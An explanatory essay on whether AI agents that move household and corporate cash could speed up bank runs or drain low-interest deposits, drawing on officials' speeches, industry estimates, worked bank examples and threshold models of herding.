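Barr had been speaking about AI before he warned of deposit runs. In February 2025, as vice chair for supervision, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that generative AI could lead to herding and greater market volatility because agents told to maximise profit might settle on the same strategies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Says AI's Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale* (2025). Barr (2026), in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, said in Milan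 that it was his fourth speech in a year devoted exclusively to AI. He spoke in a personal capacity and said he was optimistic about AI's long-term promise if people managed the risks.

Even in Milan, much of his argument about shared models concerned traders. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that he said traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could respond similarly to news, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could disrupt markets. He added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

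Other central bankers have mostly discussed market and technology risks. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, spoke in November 2026 about falls in the value of AI investments, reliance on a few technology suppliers, and cyberattacks. According to EconoTimes, he described investors withdrawing money from funds that held AI assets, not from bank deposits, in response to a change in market expectations.

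Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England covered more kinds of agent in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June. The three uses of AI on her "radar" were cyber capabilities, trading, and payments and commerce. She said agents responding to the same prompts or triggers could amplify market volatility, which is close to Barr's reasoning but applied to trading. She mentioned deposit insurance only as a comparison, when she asked how customers could keep using a bank's services after a cyberattack.

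| Speaker | Date | Subject of the warning | Timescale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barr | February 2025 | Financial markets | None given | Bloomberg Law |
| Johnson | December 2025 | Bank deposits | Seconds | Citizen Portal |
| Foster | June 2026 | Bank deposits | Seconds | Banking Dive |
| Breeden | June 2026 | Trading, payments, cyberattacks | None given | Breeden |
| Barr | November 2026 | Bank deposits and trading | Minutes | Infobae |
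| Vujčić | November 2026 | AI investments, suppliers, cyberattacks | None given | EconoTimes |

Of the three central bankers in the table, only Barr warned about deposits. Foster is a legislator and Johnson an academic. Danielsson and Uthemann listed the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, among the bodies that had recognised AI's importance for financial stability by May 2025. Recognising a general risk from AI does not mean that these bodies expect agents to cause bank runs, so they should not be counted as supporters of Barr's warning.

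The difference may partly reflect whose AI the officials had in mind. A central bank that asks how financial firms use AI will hear about trading desks, fraud checks and software suppliers. But an agent that manages cash may belong to a customer, so a bank could lose deposits to agents without using AI itself. Breeden did consider customers' agents, but mainly as shopping tools. She said in June that consumers had so far mostly used them for recommendations and still made the payments themselves, though companies were working to automate payment too. She also said that her list of concerns could look different within a year.

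## The case that the search for higher interest is the larger danger

The agents in Barr's Milan speech moved money to earn better interest as well as to escape weak banks. A yield-driven outflow is money leaving a bank for better interest elsewhere, without fear that the bank will fail. It can happen without bad news, and deposit insurance does not stop it, because an insured customer gains as much from a better rate as an uninsured one. It would usually take months or years, whereas Barr spoke of minutes. People who worry about it expect agents to weaken banks through sensible, routine cash management across millions of accounts.

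### Slok's warning

In *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* (27 September 2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, set out the best-known version of this worry. He argued that assistants such as Muse, Meta's personal agent, could soon automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 per cent, while the average American current (checking) account pays 0.1 per cent. According to World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了*, Slok listed 11 accounts at online banks and financial technology firms, led by Adelfi's at 5 per cent and SoFi's at 4.5 per cent. A customer with $10,000 would earn between $330 and $500 a year in these accounts instead of $10.

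If every household used an agent this way, Slok reasoned, banks could lose much of the cheap money they lend out, and the whole financial system would have a problem. It is very uncertain whether every household would. World Journal noted that Plaid's announcement of its connection to Muse described customers viewing their balances and transactions but did not mention transfers. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thought Slok might be premature, though not by much.

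Slok's scenario is also a bank run only in a loose sense. A customer who moves her savings to SoFi for 4.5 per cent gives the other depositors at her old bank no reason to hurry. They can get the same rate next month, and the bank will still repay them.

Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells credit investments, which compete with banks for savers' money and for borrowers. Apollo's *The Financial System Is Changing* described a growing role for private credit, which is lending by investment funds, and attributed it partly to banks' use of deposits to finance long-term loans. Slok (2026), in *AI and Financial Stability*, a talk for the European Central Bank, said that a pension fund was a better source of money for a 20-year data centre than deposits that customers can withdraw overnight. Consultancies that make a similar case, such as McKinsey, Capco and Curinos,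 sell advice to banks. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits* (2026) promised practical steps for protecting deposits. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and much of it is arithmetic that anyone can check.

### What customers' inertia is worth

Banks earn about two-thirds of their income from the gap between what they pay depositors and what they charge borrowers, according to iProfesional's *Agentes de IA que asisten a ahorristas podrían costarle a los bancos*. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion of deposits that pay no interest, or 16 per cent of everything they owe. Paying 3 per cent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their profits. Dagens PS's *Storbankernas rädsla* attributes these estimates to the Financial Times.

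The $47 billion figure holds only if all the interest-free money reprices. To see what happens when only some of it does, suppose a bank has $100 of deposits, all paying 0.1 per cent, and makes a yearly profit of $1, which is roughly what the three big banks' figures imply for every $100 they owe. Agents then find some of its customers a rate of 4 per cent. The bank must either match that rate to keep the money or replace it by borrowing elsewhere at 4 per cent. Either way, it pays an extra 3.9 cents a year on each of those dollars.

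| Deposits that agents move or reprice | Extra cost a year | Profit left |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| $10 | $0.39 | $0.61 |
| $30 | $1.17 | −$0.17 |

The bank stops making a profit once agents have repriced about $26. Tax makes the fall in profit a little smaller, because interest costs reduce taxable profit. At the American federal rate of 21 per cent, profit after tax would fall by 31 cents in the middle row and by 92 cents, nearly all of it, in the bottom row.

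The bank could keep the $30 by offering 4 per cent to everybody, but that would cost an extra $3.90 a year, more than three times what it costs to let the money go and borrow instead. As long as few customers shop around, a bank does better to lose them and keep paying the rest 0.1 per cent. In *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?*, Pizzolato quoted Daniela Hawkins, a partner at Capco, who said that a large regional bank had never had to worry about her savings because she was too busy to think about them. An agent could manage savings for her and a million people like her. If each had $10,000 in the bank, their deposits would total $10 billion.

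McKinsey's estimate is of a similar size. Computer Weekly's *Banks’ AI cost-cutting benefits won’t last, will ‘erode’ profits* reported the firm's calculation that banks' profits on deposits could fall by 20 per cent or more if 5 to 10 per cent of current-account balances moved to the best rates. Current accounts that pay nothing hold about $23 trillion of the world's $70 trillion of consumer deposits, so a tenth of them is only about 3 per cent of the total. Repricing $3 in the example would take 12 per cent of the bank's whole profit, whereas McKinsey's figure covers only profit on deposits.

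Bank takeovers also put a price on depositors' inertia. When one American bank buys another, it values the target's cheap and stable deposits, usually at 2 to 3 per cent of the balances, according to figures from Mercer Capital cited by iProfesional. Across the $20 trillion deposited in American banks, that comes to about $500 billion, or a tenth of the stock-market value of the country's listed banks. Shareholders would lose roughly that much if every deposit paid close to market rates. Banks could absorb the loss on average, but some depend on cheap deposits to stay solvent.

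### Why cheap deposits matter most when rates rise

Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov, Philipp Schnabl and Olivier Wang explained this dependence in the theoretical paper *Banking on Uninsured Deposits* (2023). Rising rates reduce the value of a bank's long-dated loans and bonds, as they did at SVB. But they also make its cheap deposits worth more, because the bank earns more on the money while still paying depositors very little. The gain can offset the loss as long as the depositors stay.

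The hypothetical bank introduced earlier, which was suggested by SVB's losses, owes 100 depositors $1 each, pays them no interest, and owns bonds that will repay $103.40. The table compares a low market return of 2 per cent with a high one of 10 per cent, both over the remaining life of the bonds.

| | Return of 2% | Return of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the bonds today | $101.37 | $94.00 |
| Value today of repaying depositors at the end | $98.04 | $90.91 |
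| What the bank is worth if everyone stays | $3.33 | $3.09 |
| What it is worth if everyone leaves today | $1.37 | −$6.00 |

As long as depositors stay, the bank is worth a little over $3 both before and after the rise in rates. At the low rate it could pay everybody today, so nobody has a reason to run. After the rise it is $6 short of being able to do so, and it survives only because each depositor who stays is worth about 9 cents to it. Drechsler and his co-authors likewise found in their model that runs are not possible at low interest rates but become possible when rates rise. A bank can protect itself by holding shorter-dated assets, but then it loses money if rates fall, because its cheap deposits lose value and it doesn't gain enough on long bonds to offset the loss.

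Agents that search for interest attack this bank without frightening anyone. At the high rate its tipping point is 34 withdrawals. Now suppose agents obtain the full market return for k of its depositors. The bank no longer gains anything from their money, and the number of other depositors who can leave safely falls to

34 − k.

The tipping point drops from 34 withdrawals to 24 if ten deposits are repriced, and to 4 if thirty are. If more than 34 are repriced, the bank cannot repay everyone even if nobody runs.

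This makes insured households more important, even though their agents would add little to a panic. Suppose 30 of this bank's depositors are uninsured, too few to reach a tipping point of 34. If agents then move ten insured customers to banks with better rates, 25 more withdrawals are enough, and the 30 uninsured depositors are in danger from each other even though nothing about their own accounts has changed.

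Investors do not yet seem to connect the risk of rising interest rates with the risk from AI agents. iProfesional reported that in a survey by the bank Truist in late September 2026, more than half of institutional investors named interest-rate increases as the largest risk to the value of banks, and very few named AI agents. In the model, the two risks compound each other because higher rates lower the price of the bonds and widen the gap that an agent can exploit.

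### Money that walked out before there were agents

In *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"* (2024), Naz Koont, Tano Santos and Luigi Zingales studied whether digital banking had already made depositors less loyal. They compared American banks that had a digital platform with banks that did not. When the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate, deposits left the digital banks faster, and the cost of the deposits that stayed rose more. They use "bank walk" for withdrawals that are faster than customers' old habits would suggest but involve none of the panic of a run.

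This is the closest thing to direct evidence for Slok's view, because it concerns real deposits and an earlier technology that did some of what agents might do. The evidence is limited because banks choose whether to go digital, and those that do may attract customers who would have chased better rates anyway. An app also only makes it easier to carry out a decision the customer has already made. An agent could notice the better rate and make the decision too, so its effect might be larger, though no study has yet measured it.

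There are also precedents outside America. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* pointed to Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund that let people earn interest on idle cash in a payment app. By 2017, about four years after it opened, users had moved $268 billion into it. Raisin, a mainly European marketplace for savings accounts, has gathered more than $80 billion and placed it with over 250 banks. Both show that many people will move their money when someone makes it easy, but also that they do so slowly. Yu'e Bao grew by an average of about $180 million a day, an amount that SVB's customers asked to withdraw every two minutes on 9 March 2023.

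### How a slow drain could become a run

A slow drain could still produce the bad news that starts a fast run. Suppose agents in the repricing example have found 4 per cent for $20 of the $100 of deposits. The bank's yearly profit falls from $1 to 22 cents, leaving little to add to its capital. Its next quarterly accounts show the fall in profit and the loss of cheap deposits. Some of its uninsured customers have agents whose withdrawal triggers depend on those figures, and these agents then move the customers' money out for safety rather than for higher interest.

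A bank's share price could show signs of trouble before its deposits do. Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty* reported that an index of 24 American banks had fallen 10.2 per cent from its peak on 17 August 2026, and that the news site Axios linked part of the fall to Muse. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, and the fall is not evidence that deposits had moved. But an agent set to look for signs of weakness could easily monitor a bank's share price.

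SVB went through something like this sequence without agents. Deposits flowed out slowly in 2022, and depositors panicked only after the bank had sold securities at a loss. If agents steadily move deposits to higher yields, they could force another bank into the same kind of sale. Trying to keep deposits is also risky, since a bank that suddenly doubles its savings rate may look desperate for cash.

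Each step in this argument can fail. A bank with months of warning can cut costs, sell new shares or borrow for longer periods. The argument is strongest for banks that already have large losses on long-dated assets and many uninsured depositors. For a bank with neither, losing cheap deposits mostly means lower profits.

### How banks could respond

A bank's simplest response is to pay savers more. Realtid's *AI kan ge bankkunden makt över sparräntan* says a bank must raise its rates or accept that the money will go to a competitor. The $47 billion a year that three banks would lose would go to their customers. When a customer moves money from JPMorgan to SoFi, it stays in the banking system. Even if she buys into a money-market fund, the fund usually spends her money on securities, and the sellers end up with bank deposits. Banks as a group would therefore face higher funding costs more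 than a loss of funding, and borrowers might bear part of those costs through higher loan rates. This makes Slok's warning about the whole system weaker than the case that some individual banks would be in trouble.

Banks could also offer their own agents. Analysts at Bank of America expected banks to reduce the risk by developing their own AI tools, according to Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar*. They added in an October 2026 note that banks might have to adapt their services, because agents could end up choosing and managing products for customers. One of the analysts, Ebrahim Poonawala, had earlier told clients that agents moving spare cash to better-paying alternatives were a real threat to banks' interest margins, Parkiet reported. If a bank's own agent moved a customer's spare dollar into its savings account at 2.5 per cent, the bank would pay an extra 2.4 cents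 a year instead of 3.9, and would keep the customer. She would get less than the best rate, so this works only if she accepts an agent that does not look elsewhere. Bank of America is also one of the three banks holding the $1.6 trillion, and it has its own reasons to expect that banks will cope.

The bank's own savings from AI would help, but so far they are small. iProfesional reported that Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, put the gains from the bank's AI improvements at $800 million. That is less than 2 per cent of the $47 billion.

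In October 2026 JPMorgan refused to let outside agents operate in customers' accounts while it built its own tools, and Citi and Bank of America also restricted them, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. The banks cited security and the question of who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* also lists the fear of losing deposits among their concerns. Whatever the motive, such a block protects low-interest deposits only partly. JPMorgan and Citi still let some services read a customer's balances with her permission, so an agent could tell her about a better rate and she could make the transfer herself.

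An agent that looks only at the interest rate could serve its customer badly. Realtid listed deposit insurance, fees, withdrawal limits and lock-in periods among the things an agent would have to weigh, and Dagens PS warned of high rates that last only for an introductory period. A bank in trouble may also offer the highest rate because it cannot borrow elsewhere, and an insured saver loses nothing by accepting it. If millions of agents ranked banks by rate alone, they would send insured money to some of the weakest banks and withdraw it as soon as another bank paid more.

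## The case that agents would change little or make runs rarer

An agent's owner could tell it to keep her money safe rather than chase the highest rate, and if it did this well, she might never have a reason to join a run. Nobody seems to have published a full case that agents would change runs little or make them rarer. Parts of the case here come from bank executives' answers to investors' questions and from a company that arranges insurance for large deposits. The rest is inference from how deposit insurance works.

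### Most households have little to flee

Rob Blackwell wrote that "insured deposits don't run" in *How Generative AI Agents Could Threaten Financial Stability*, a discussion on a bankers' forum (Blackwell, 2024). He is head of external affairs at IntraFi, an American company that spreads large deposits among banks so that insurance covers all of the money. A forum member had asked whether an AI model might read that IntraFi had deposits at SVB and advise customers to move their money. Blackwell replied that the deposits belonged to 2,000 customers and were fully insured, and that an AI would in theory know this, so it could not act on an irrational fear. He added that worried customers who called after SVB failed stayed once they heard that they were covered. IntraFi sells that cover, so he had a commercial reason to stress how well it works.

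Household balances are usually far below the $250,000 insurance limit. At an investor conference in June 2026, executives said that the median consumer balance at Truist was about $1,500 and that the average Citizens customer had about $3,500 in an everyday account, Banking Dive reported. An analyst had asked them about customers seeking higher yields, not about panics, but the figures are relevant to panics too, because customers with so little in the bank would lose nothing if it failed. Gunjan Kedia, who runs U.S. Bank, called the story about AI and deposits overblown. Jim DeMare of Bank of America was more cautious and said that "you can't dismiss anything". All of them were speaking to investors, whom they had reason to reassure.

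The national figures for early 2023 fit this view. Fox Business' *Banking crisis caused US bank deposits to fall* (2023) reported Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) data showing that insured deposits rose in the first quarter, while total deposits fell by the most since quarterly records began in 1984. But the national total doesn't show whether insured customers left shaky banks for stronger ones, because their money is still counted in it. Some of the increase in insured deposits came from large depositors who split their balances to get more of their money insured.

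Insurance may not calm everyone. In a British study reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), researchers showed bank customers samples of AI-generated disinformation about banks, and a third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money. It is much easier to say this than to do it, but Britain also insures deposits, and many of these customers probably had less in the bank than the insured limit.

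An insured customer might still worry about going a few days without access to her money. Today she moves it only if that worry outweighs the trouble of moving it. An agent would remove most of the trouble, so a much smaller worry could be enough to make her move. The standing order that Bill Foster imagined, to leave at the first rumour, would apply whether or not the money was insured. Blackwell's argument therefore holds only for agents that check whether the money is covered and treat covered money as safe.

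Households also hold most of the accounts but a smaller share of the money. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Reciprocal Deposits and the Banking Turmoil of 2023* (2024), just over half of the money in American commercial banks was uninsured in 2021.

### Large depositors are already quick

Runs by uninsured depositors triggered the failures of SVB and Signature, according to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023). Much of the uninsured money belonged to companies. They have less to gain from an agent than households do, because large companies have long moved their money electronically. At the June conference, several executives said finance chiefs and treasurers already manage corporate cash closely. McKinsey described smaller firms that automate their daily cash reports, forecasts and transfers with software.

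The executives were again talking about interest, but their point can be extended to runs. If uninsured depositors could ask to withdraw a quarter of SVB's deposits in a day without agents, agents may not be able to make runs much faster. The Bloomberg editorial *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) started from the same fact but concluded that future panics could be even faster.

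Whether extra speed matters depends on what the bank could have done with the time. A day was already too short for SVB, but other banks had longer and used it. PacWest and Western Alliance, West Coast banks with customers similar to SVB's, both moved large amounts of uninsured money into arrangements like IntraFi's in 2023. At PacWest these reached 30 per cent of deposits. The Cleveland Fed credited this with giving PacWest enough time to raise capital and merge, and Western Alliance stayed independent. Neither could have done this if its uninsured customers had all left in an afternoon.

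Agents might add little to the fastest runs but much more to the slower ones that banks now survive. Curinos expected AI tools to spread fastest among customers who already look for the best rates, including large companies and holders of large uninsured balances. If Curinos is right, agents will reach the deposits that matter most in a run before they reach most households.

### Agents that read the accounts

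A person who hears that her bank is in trouble has no quick way to check. An agent could read the bank's financial statements in seconds and leave the money where it is if the bank is sound. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a European Central Bank simulation of withdrawals from investment funds in which agents built on language models did not withdraw money needlessly, though they made different predictions about what the others would do.

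There is some historical evidence that sound banks can survive a panic. In a 1997 paper on the Chicago panic of June 1932, summarised in the course notes *Bank Runs and Failures*, Calomiris and Mason found that depositors ran on solvent and insolvent banks alike, but the runs did not cause the solvent ones to fail. The banks that failed had been weaker before the panic began. If agents could identify the weak banks in advance, the sound ones might not suffer runs at all.

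But knowing that a bank is sound is not enough to make staying the right choice. In the bank with 100 depositors and good loans, a depositor who stays gets $1.05 if only 20 others withdraw. If everyone else runs, she gets nothing. If she leaves early, she gets $1 either way. Let q be the chance of a full run. Staying is the better choice only if

1.05 × (1 − q) ≥ 1,

which means that q must be no more than 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. An agent that is certain the loans are good should still withdraw if it thinks a full run is any likelier than that. If it expects any run to stop at 40 withdrawals, after which each stayer gets 90 cents, it can accept a chance of up to one in three. Most real depositors earn less than 5 per cent by waiting, so they should accept even less risk.

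An agent therefore cannot ignore a false rumour, because other depositors may act on it. If a third of the example bank's customers acted as the people in the British study said they would, 33 would leave, which is more than the tipping point of 28. A careful agent that expected this would be right to leave too. If every depositor had a careful agent, and every agent could count on the others being careful, a false rumour would have no effect. But for many years, agents would share banks with people and with agents that follow cruder rules.

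Agents that read carefully also make a run on a weak bank more likely, as in Phillips's replay of SVB's last days. There would probably be fewer runs on sound banks and more on weak ones.

### Whether weak banks ought to suffer runs

Some economists would count that as an improvement. Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn argued in 1991 that letting depositors withdraw on demand deters bankers from misusing their money, because misuse could set off a run. A banker knows more than his depositors about what he does with their money, but those who watch him can withdraw when they see something wrong. Paying people in the order they arrive rewards those who took the trouble to watch.

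Agents could strengthen this discipline. Few people read their bank's financial statements, because it takes hours and small depositors gain little. Software could read every bank's statements each quarter at almost no cost. *Depositor discipline and the banking panic of 2023* cites research on how deposit insurance weakens depositors' incentive to monitor banks, including a 2022 paper by Calomiris and Sophia Chen that linked the spread of insurance to a worldwide rise in bank risk since the 1970s.

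Other economists emphasize the damage runs do. Diamond and Dybvig were concerned about the borrowers whose loans a failing bank calls in, and Krogstrup and colleagues warned that a run at one bank can spread to others. A run can also add to the loss at a bank that should close. In the version of the example bank whose loans will repay only 90 cents on the dollar, the loss is $8 if a regulator closes the bank and waits for the loans to mature. If all the depositors run and the bank has to sell its loans for 70 cents on the dollar, it raises $76 and the loss is $24.

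Speed weakens the case for discipline as well. A bank that loses 2 per cent of its deposits each week has some warning and time to change course, but one that loses most of them in minutes does not. The threat of a sudden run might still have made its managers more careful beforehand, but that benefit is hard to observe because it consists of risks that banks never took.

### Insuring large balances in advance

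Agents might also remove the reason to run by keeping every balance under the insurance limit. Krogstrup and colleagues mentioned spreading money across banks as something a customer might ask an AI tool to do. They did not argue that this would make runs rarer, but that follows from the limit applying separately at each bank. A start-up with $20 million could insure all of it by using 80 banks, and software could manage 80 accounts far more easily than a person could.

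Companies already spread large deposits across several banks to keep them insured, without AI agents. IntraFi opened a network for fixed-term deposits in 2003 and added an automatic cash sweep in 2010. *Reciprocal Deposit Networks and Funding Stability* (Lu and Scida, 2026) gives the example of a customer with $1 million at her bank. The bank keeps $250,000, and the network places $250,000 at each of three other banks. Together, those banks send back $750,000 of their own customers' money. Economists call these exchanged sums reciprocal deposits. The customer deals with one bank and is fully insured, and her bank has as much funding as before.

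Reciprocal deposits grew from $43 billion at the end of 2017 to $157 billion at the end of 2022, and passed $222 billion within two weeks of SVB's collapse, according to Kim, Kundu and Purnanandam's *The Economics of Network-Based Deposit Insurance* (2025). *The Rise of Reciprocal Deposits* (2025), by R&T, another network operator, put the total at about $440 billion. That is still only roughly 2 per cent of the $20.5 trillion of deposits that KBRA's *KFI’s Quarterly Banking Overview* (2026) gave for early 2026. Lu and Scida found that about 47 per cent of American banks took part at the end of 2025.

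The networks seem to have helped in 2023. That year, total deposits at banks already in a network grew by 2.65 percentage points more than at other banks. Those banks may have been better managed, so Kim and colleagues also made a narrower comparison. A 2018 change in the law had made reciprocal deposits cheaper for banks to hold. Among banks with public-sector customers, those that joined a network around that time gained about 1.6 per cent in deposits during the crisis, compared with those that did not. Lu and Scida used daily payment records to check whether banks had merely swapped one kind of funding for another. They found that banks with earlier access to a network had larger net inflows of money from all sources.

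An agent that split the $1 million by itself would take $750,000 out of the customer's bank, and no network would send an equal sum back. Other customers' agents might bring in money from elsewhere, but a bank like SVB, with many very large accounts, would lose far more than it gained. The bank could adjust if this happened gradually, but if agents started splitting balances only after a scare, the withdrawals would themselves be a run.

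Existing networks cannot easily absorb such a rush, because a bank needs six months or more to become fully operational in one. The 2018 law also gave reciprocal deposits favourable treatment only up to $5 billion or 20 per cent of a bank's liabilities, whichever was lower. Five billion dollars was about 3 per cent of SVB's deposits. Congress raised the cap in July 2026. The largest depositors would not find enough banks, since insuring $1 billion in this way takes 4,000.

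Money that an agent has spread across many banks may also leave faster. A customer with accounts at 80 banks always has somewhere else to send it. IntraFi's account in The NewsLink Group (2026) describes reciprocal deposits as "sticky", but their owners still have a relationship with one home bank. Deposits split by an agent may behave more like brokered deposits, which outside firms place at banks on customers' behalf. Studies cited by the Cleveland Fed link brokered deposits to bank failures and to larger losses for the FDIC. The law therefore bars the most thinly capitalised banks from accepting them. Phillips thought agents could act much like deposit brokers, yet a bank may see only that a customer has connected her account to an outside service. The bank could therefore accept deposits that the rule was meant to keep out.

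Insurance also moves the loss to someone else. If all the depositors at the bank that is $8 short are insured, none needs to run, and the insurer pays the $8. By May 2023, the FDIC's expected losses from that year's bank failures had already passed the previous annual record, according to Money and Banking's *The Future of Deposit Insurance* (2023). Banks may also take more risk. Kim and colleagues found that banks that joined a network around 2018 later held more securities, with longer maturities, than banks that did not. The share of their commercial property loans that were seriously overdue rose by 0.46 percentage points. The researchers could not say whether the extra risk was excessive, though long-dated securities had been SVB's weakness.

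An agent that has spread its owner's money so that all of it is insured has no financial reason to read a bank's accounts, so the more agents spread deposits, the less they would discipline weak banks. The deposit networks preserve some discipline because customers can exclude particular banks. But a bank that receives no deposits from the network cannot place any through it in exchange, so its own large customers lose their extra insurance. If many agents excluded the same bank on the same day, those customers would have a reason to run.

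## Whether agents with the same threshold would withdraw together

The warnings that agents could empty a bank in minutes rest on two claims, that agents act quickly and that they act alike, and a run that fast needs both. Speed is how soon an agent moves money after the news meets its withdrawal trigger. Correlation is how closely different agents' decisions match. Suppose 100 agents decide on the same morning to leave a bank, but each sends payments only once a week, on schedules spread evenly through the week. Their decisions are perfectly correlated, yet only about 29 of them have withdrawn after two days. Agents that each act within a second of their trigger can also take weeks to leave as a group if their triggers differ enough.

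Software can plainly be quick. It is harder to say whether agents would act alike, and even agents with identical triggers might not.

### A model of thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the crowd she would have to see join first. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually everyone riots. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, so the average is a poor guide to what a crowd will do. Granovetter adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling, who listed bank runs among the uses of such models, according to *Notes for a history of the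 critical mass model*.

A version for deposits has to include news about the bank. Let s be the severity of that news, from 0 to 100, and x the share of deposits already withdrawn. All depositors have equal balances, and an agent withdraws when

s + kx ≥ its threshold.

The number k measures feedback, or how strongly earlier withdrawals push other agents to withdraw. If k is 0, agents ignore each other. If k is 40, the loss of half the deposits has the same effect as news 20 points worse. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for real agents.

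If every agent's threshold is 60, none of them withdraw at a severity of 59 and all of them withdraw at 60. Feedback makes no difference because no agent withdraws early for the others to react to.

Now let the thresholds lie evenly between a and a + W, so that W is the threshold spread. Withdrawals stop when the share of depositors who have left equals the share whose thresholds have been reached:

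x = (s + kx − a)/W, which gives x = (s − a)/(W − k),

as long as k is less than W. Once the formula gives 1 or more, everyone has left. With a = 20 and W = 80, thresholds run from 20 to 100 and the average is still 60. At a severity of 30, an eighth of the agents leave because of the news alone. If k is 40, their departure adds 5 points of pressure on the rest, so another 6.25 per cent leave, then another 3.1 per cent, and the total settles at 25 per cent.

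| Severity of news | All thresholds at 60 | Spread from 20 to 100, k = 0 | Same spread, k = 40 | Same spread, k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 100% |
| 33 | 0% | 16.3% | 32.5% | 100% |
| 59 | 0% | 48.8% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The bank with 100 depositors has a tipping point of 28 per cent. With k at 40 and a severity of 30, it can still repay everyone who stays, but at a severity of 33 it can't. In the last column, where k equals W, each round of withdrawals causes another of the same size, so the first withdrawals empty the bank, as in Granovetter's example where everyone riots.

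The formula does not include time, so the same share of deposits would leave in the end whether a round of reactions took a second or a day. Speed matters because a slower run gives the bank a chance to change the news. At a severity of 33 with k at 40, the share withdrawn is 16.3 per cent after one round, 24.4 per cent after two and 28.4 per cent after three. The bank passes its tipping point in the third round, which takes only three seconds to reach if each round lasts a second. If each round lasts a day, the bank has time to arrange a loan and announce it. If the announcement comes after the second round and lowers the severity to 25, no other agent has a reason to leave, and the bank stays below its tipping point.

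### What differing thresholds can and cannot do

When depositors have different thresholds, withdrawals build gradually instead of coming all at once. Suppose the news gets worse by one point a day. A bank whose depositors all have a threshold of 60 has no withdrawals for 59 days and loses all its deposits on the 60th. With thresholds from 20 to 100 and k at 40, the first withdrawals come just after day 20 and the bank passes its tipping point 11 days later. Without feedback, the tipping point comes 22 days after the first withdrawals. During that gap, managers can see deposits leaving and respond.

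But the withdrawals also start sooner. With the spread thresholds and k at 40, the bank passes its tipping point at a severity of about 31, whereas with identical thresholds it is safe until 60. Let m be the average threshold and t the tipping point as a share of deposits. When W is at least as large as k, the bank reaches its tipping point at a severity of

m − (½ − t)W − tk.

If t is less than one half, spreading the thresholds more widely around the same average makes the bank vulnerable to milder news. The outcome depends on the most nervous 28 per cent of depositors, and widening the spread evenly lowers their thresholds. Raising some thresholds without lowering any would avoid this.

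In a more dramatic example, Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people join in, but just above that, nearly everyone does. A wider curve contains more people who will act first and more who need to see only a few others act. If these people were depositors, slightly more variety in their thresholds would turn a small outflow that the bank could pay from its cash into a full run.

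A spread of thresholds doesn't protect a bank from very bad news either. At a severity of 60, the bank in the table loses half its deposits even without feedback. There may also be no warning if the news arrives all at once, as it did with SVB's announcement in March 2023. If one press release raised the severity from 10 to 70, 62.5 per cent of deposits would leave even without feedback.

### How much agents react to one another

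An agent can react to other withdrawals only if it can detect them. Banks do not publish their outflows by the minute, so an agent would have to infer them from a falling share price, posts about failed transfers or similar signs. A company that runs thousands of agents could see their withdrawals directly. If it passed that information to its other agents, it would raise k.

Some evidence suggests that language models copy others less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat a classic herding experiment first run on financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Information cascades, in which participants ignore what they know and follow the crowd,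 appeared in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and roughly 20 per cent of the professionals'.

That suggests a low k, but a bank run gives agents a stronger reason to follow others. Other people's choices in a herding experiment are useful only as clues about what they know, whereas withdrawals in a run also reduce the money left for those who stay.

### The same threshold but different readings

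Agents with the same threshold will withdraw together only if they read the news the same way. Suppose every threshold is 60, but each agent's estimate of the severity can be wrong by up to 5 points either way, with all errors in that range equally likely. Without feedback, withdrawals begin when the true severity passes 55 and finish at 65. Withdrawals are spread over a range in the same way in Goldstein and Pauzner's model.

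In the formula, these errors have the same effect as a threshold spread of 10. If k is 10 or more, withdrawals no longer rise gradually with severity, and the bank empties as soon as severity passes 55. If the agents were more accurate, weaker feedback would be enough to cause the same sudden run.

Whether agents withdraw together also depends on whether they share the same errors. Suppose the true severity is 50, the threshold is 60, there is no feedback and readings can be wrong by up to 12 points either way. If each agent makes its own error, about one in 12 gets a reading of 60 or more and leaves, and the bank can pay them from its cash. If all the agents buy a risk score from one supplier, they share its error, so there is a 1 in 12 chance that they all leave, and otherwise none do. Average withdrawals are the same in both cases, but only the shared score can cause a run.

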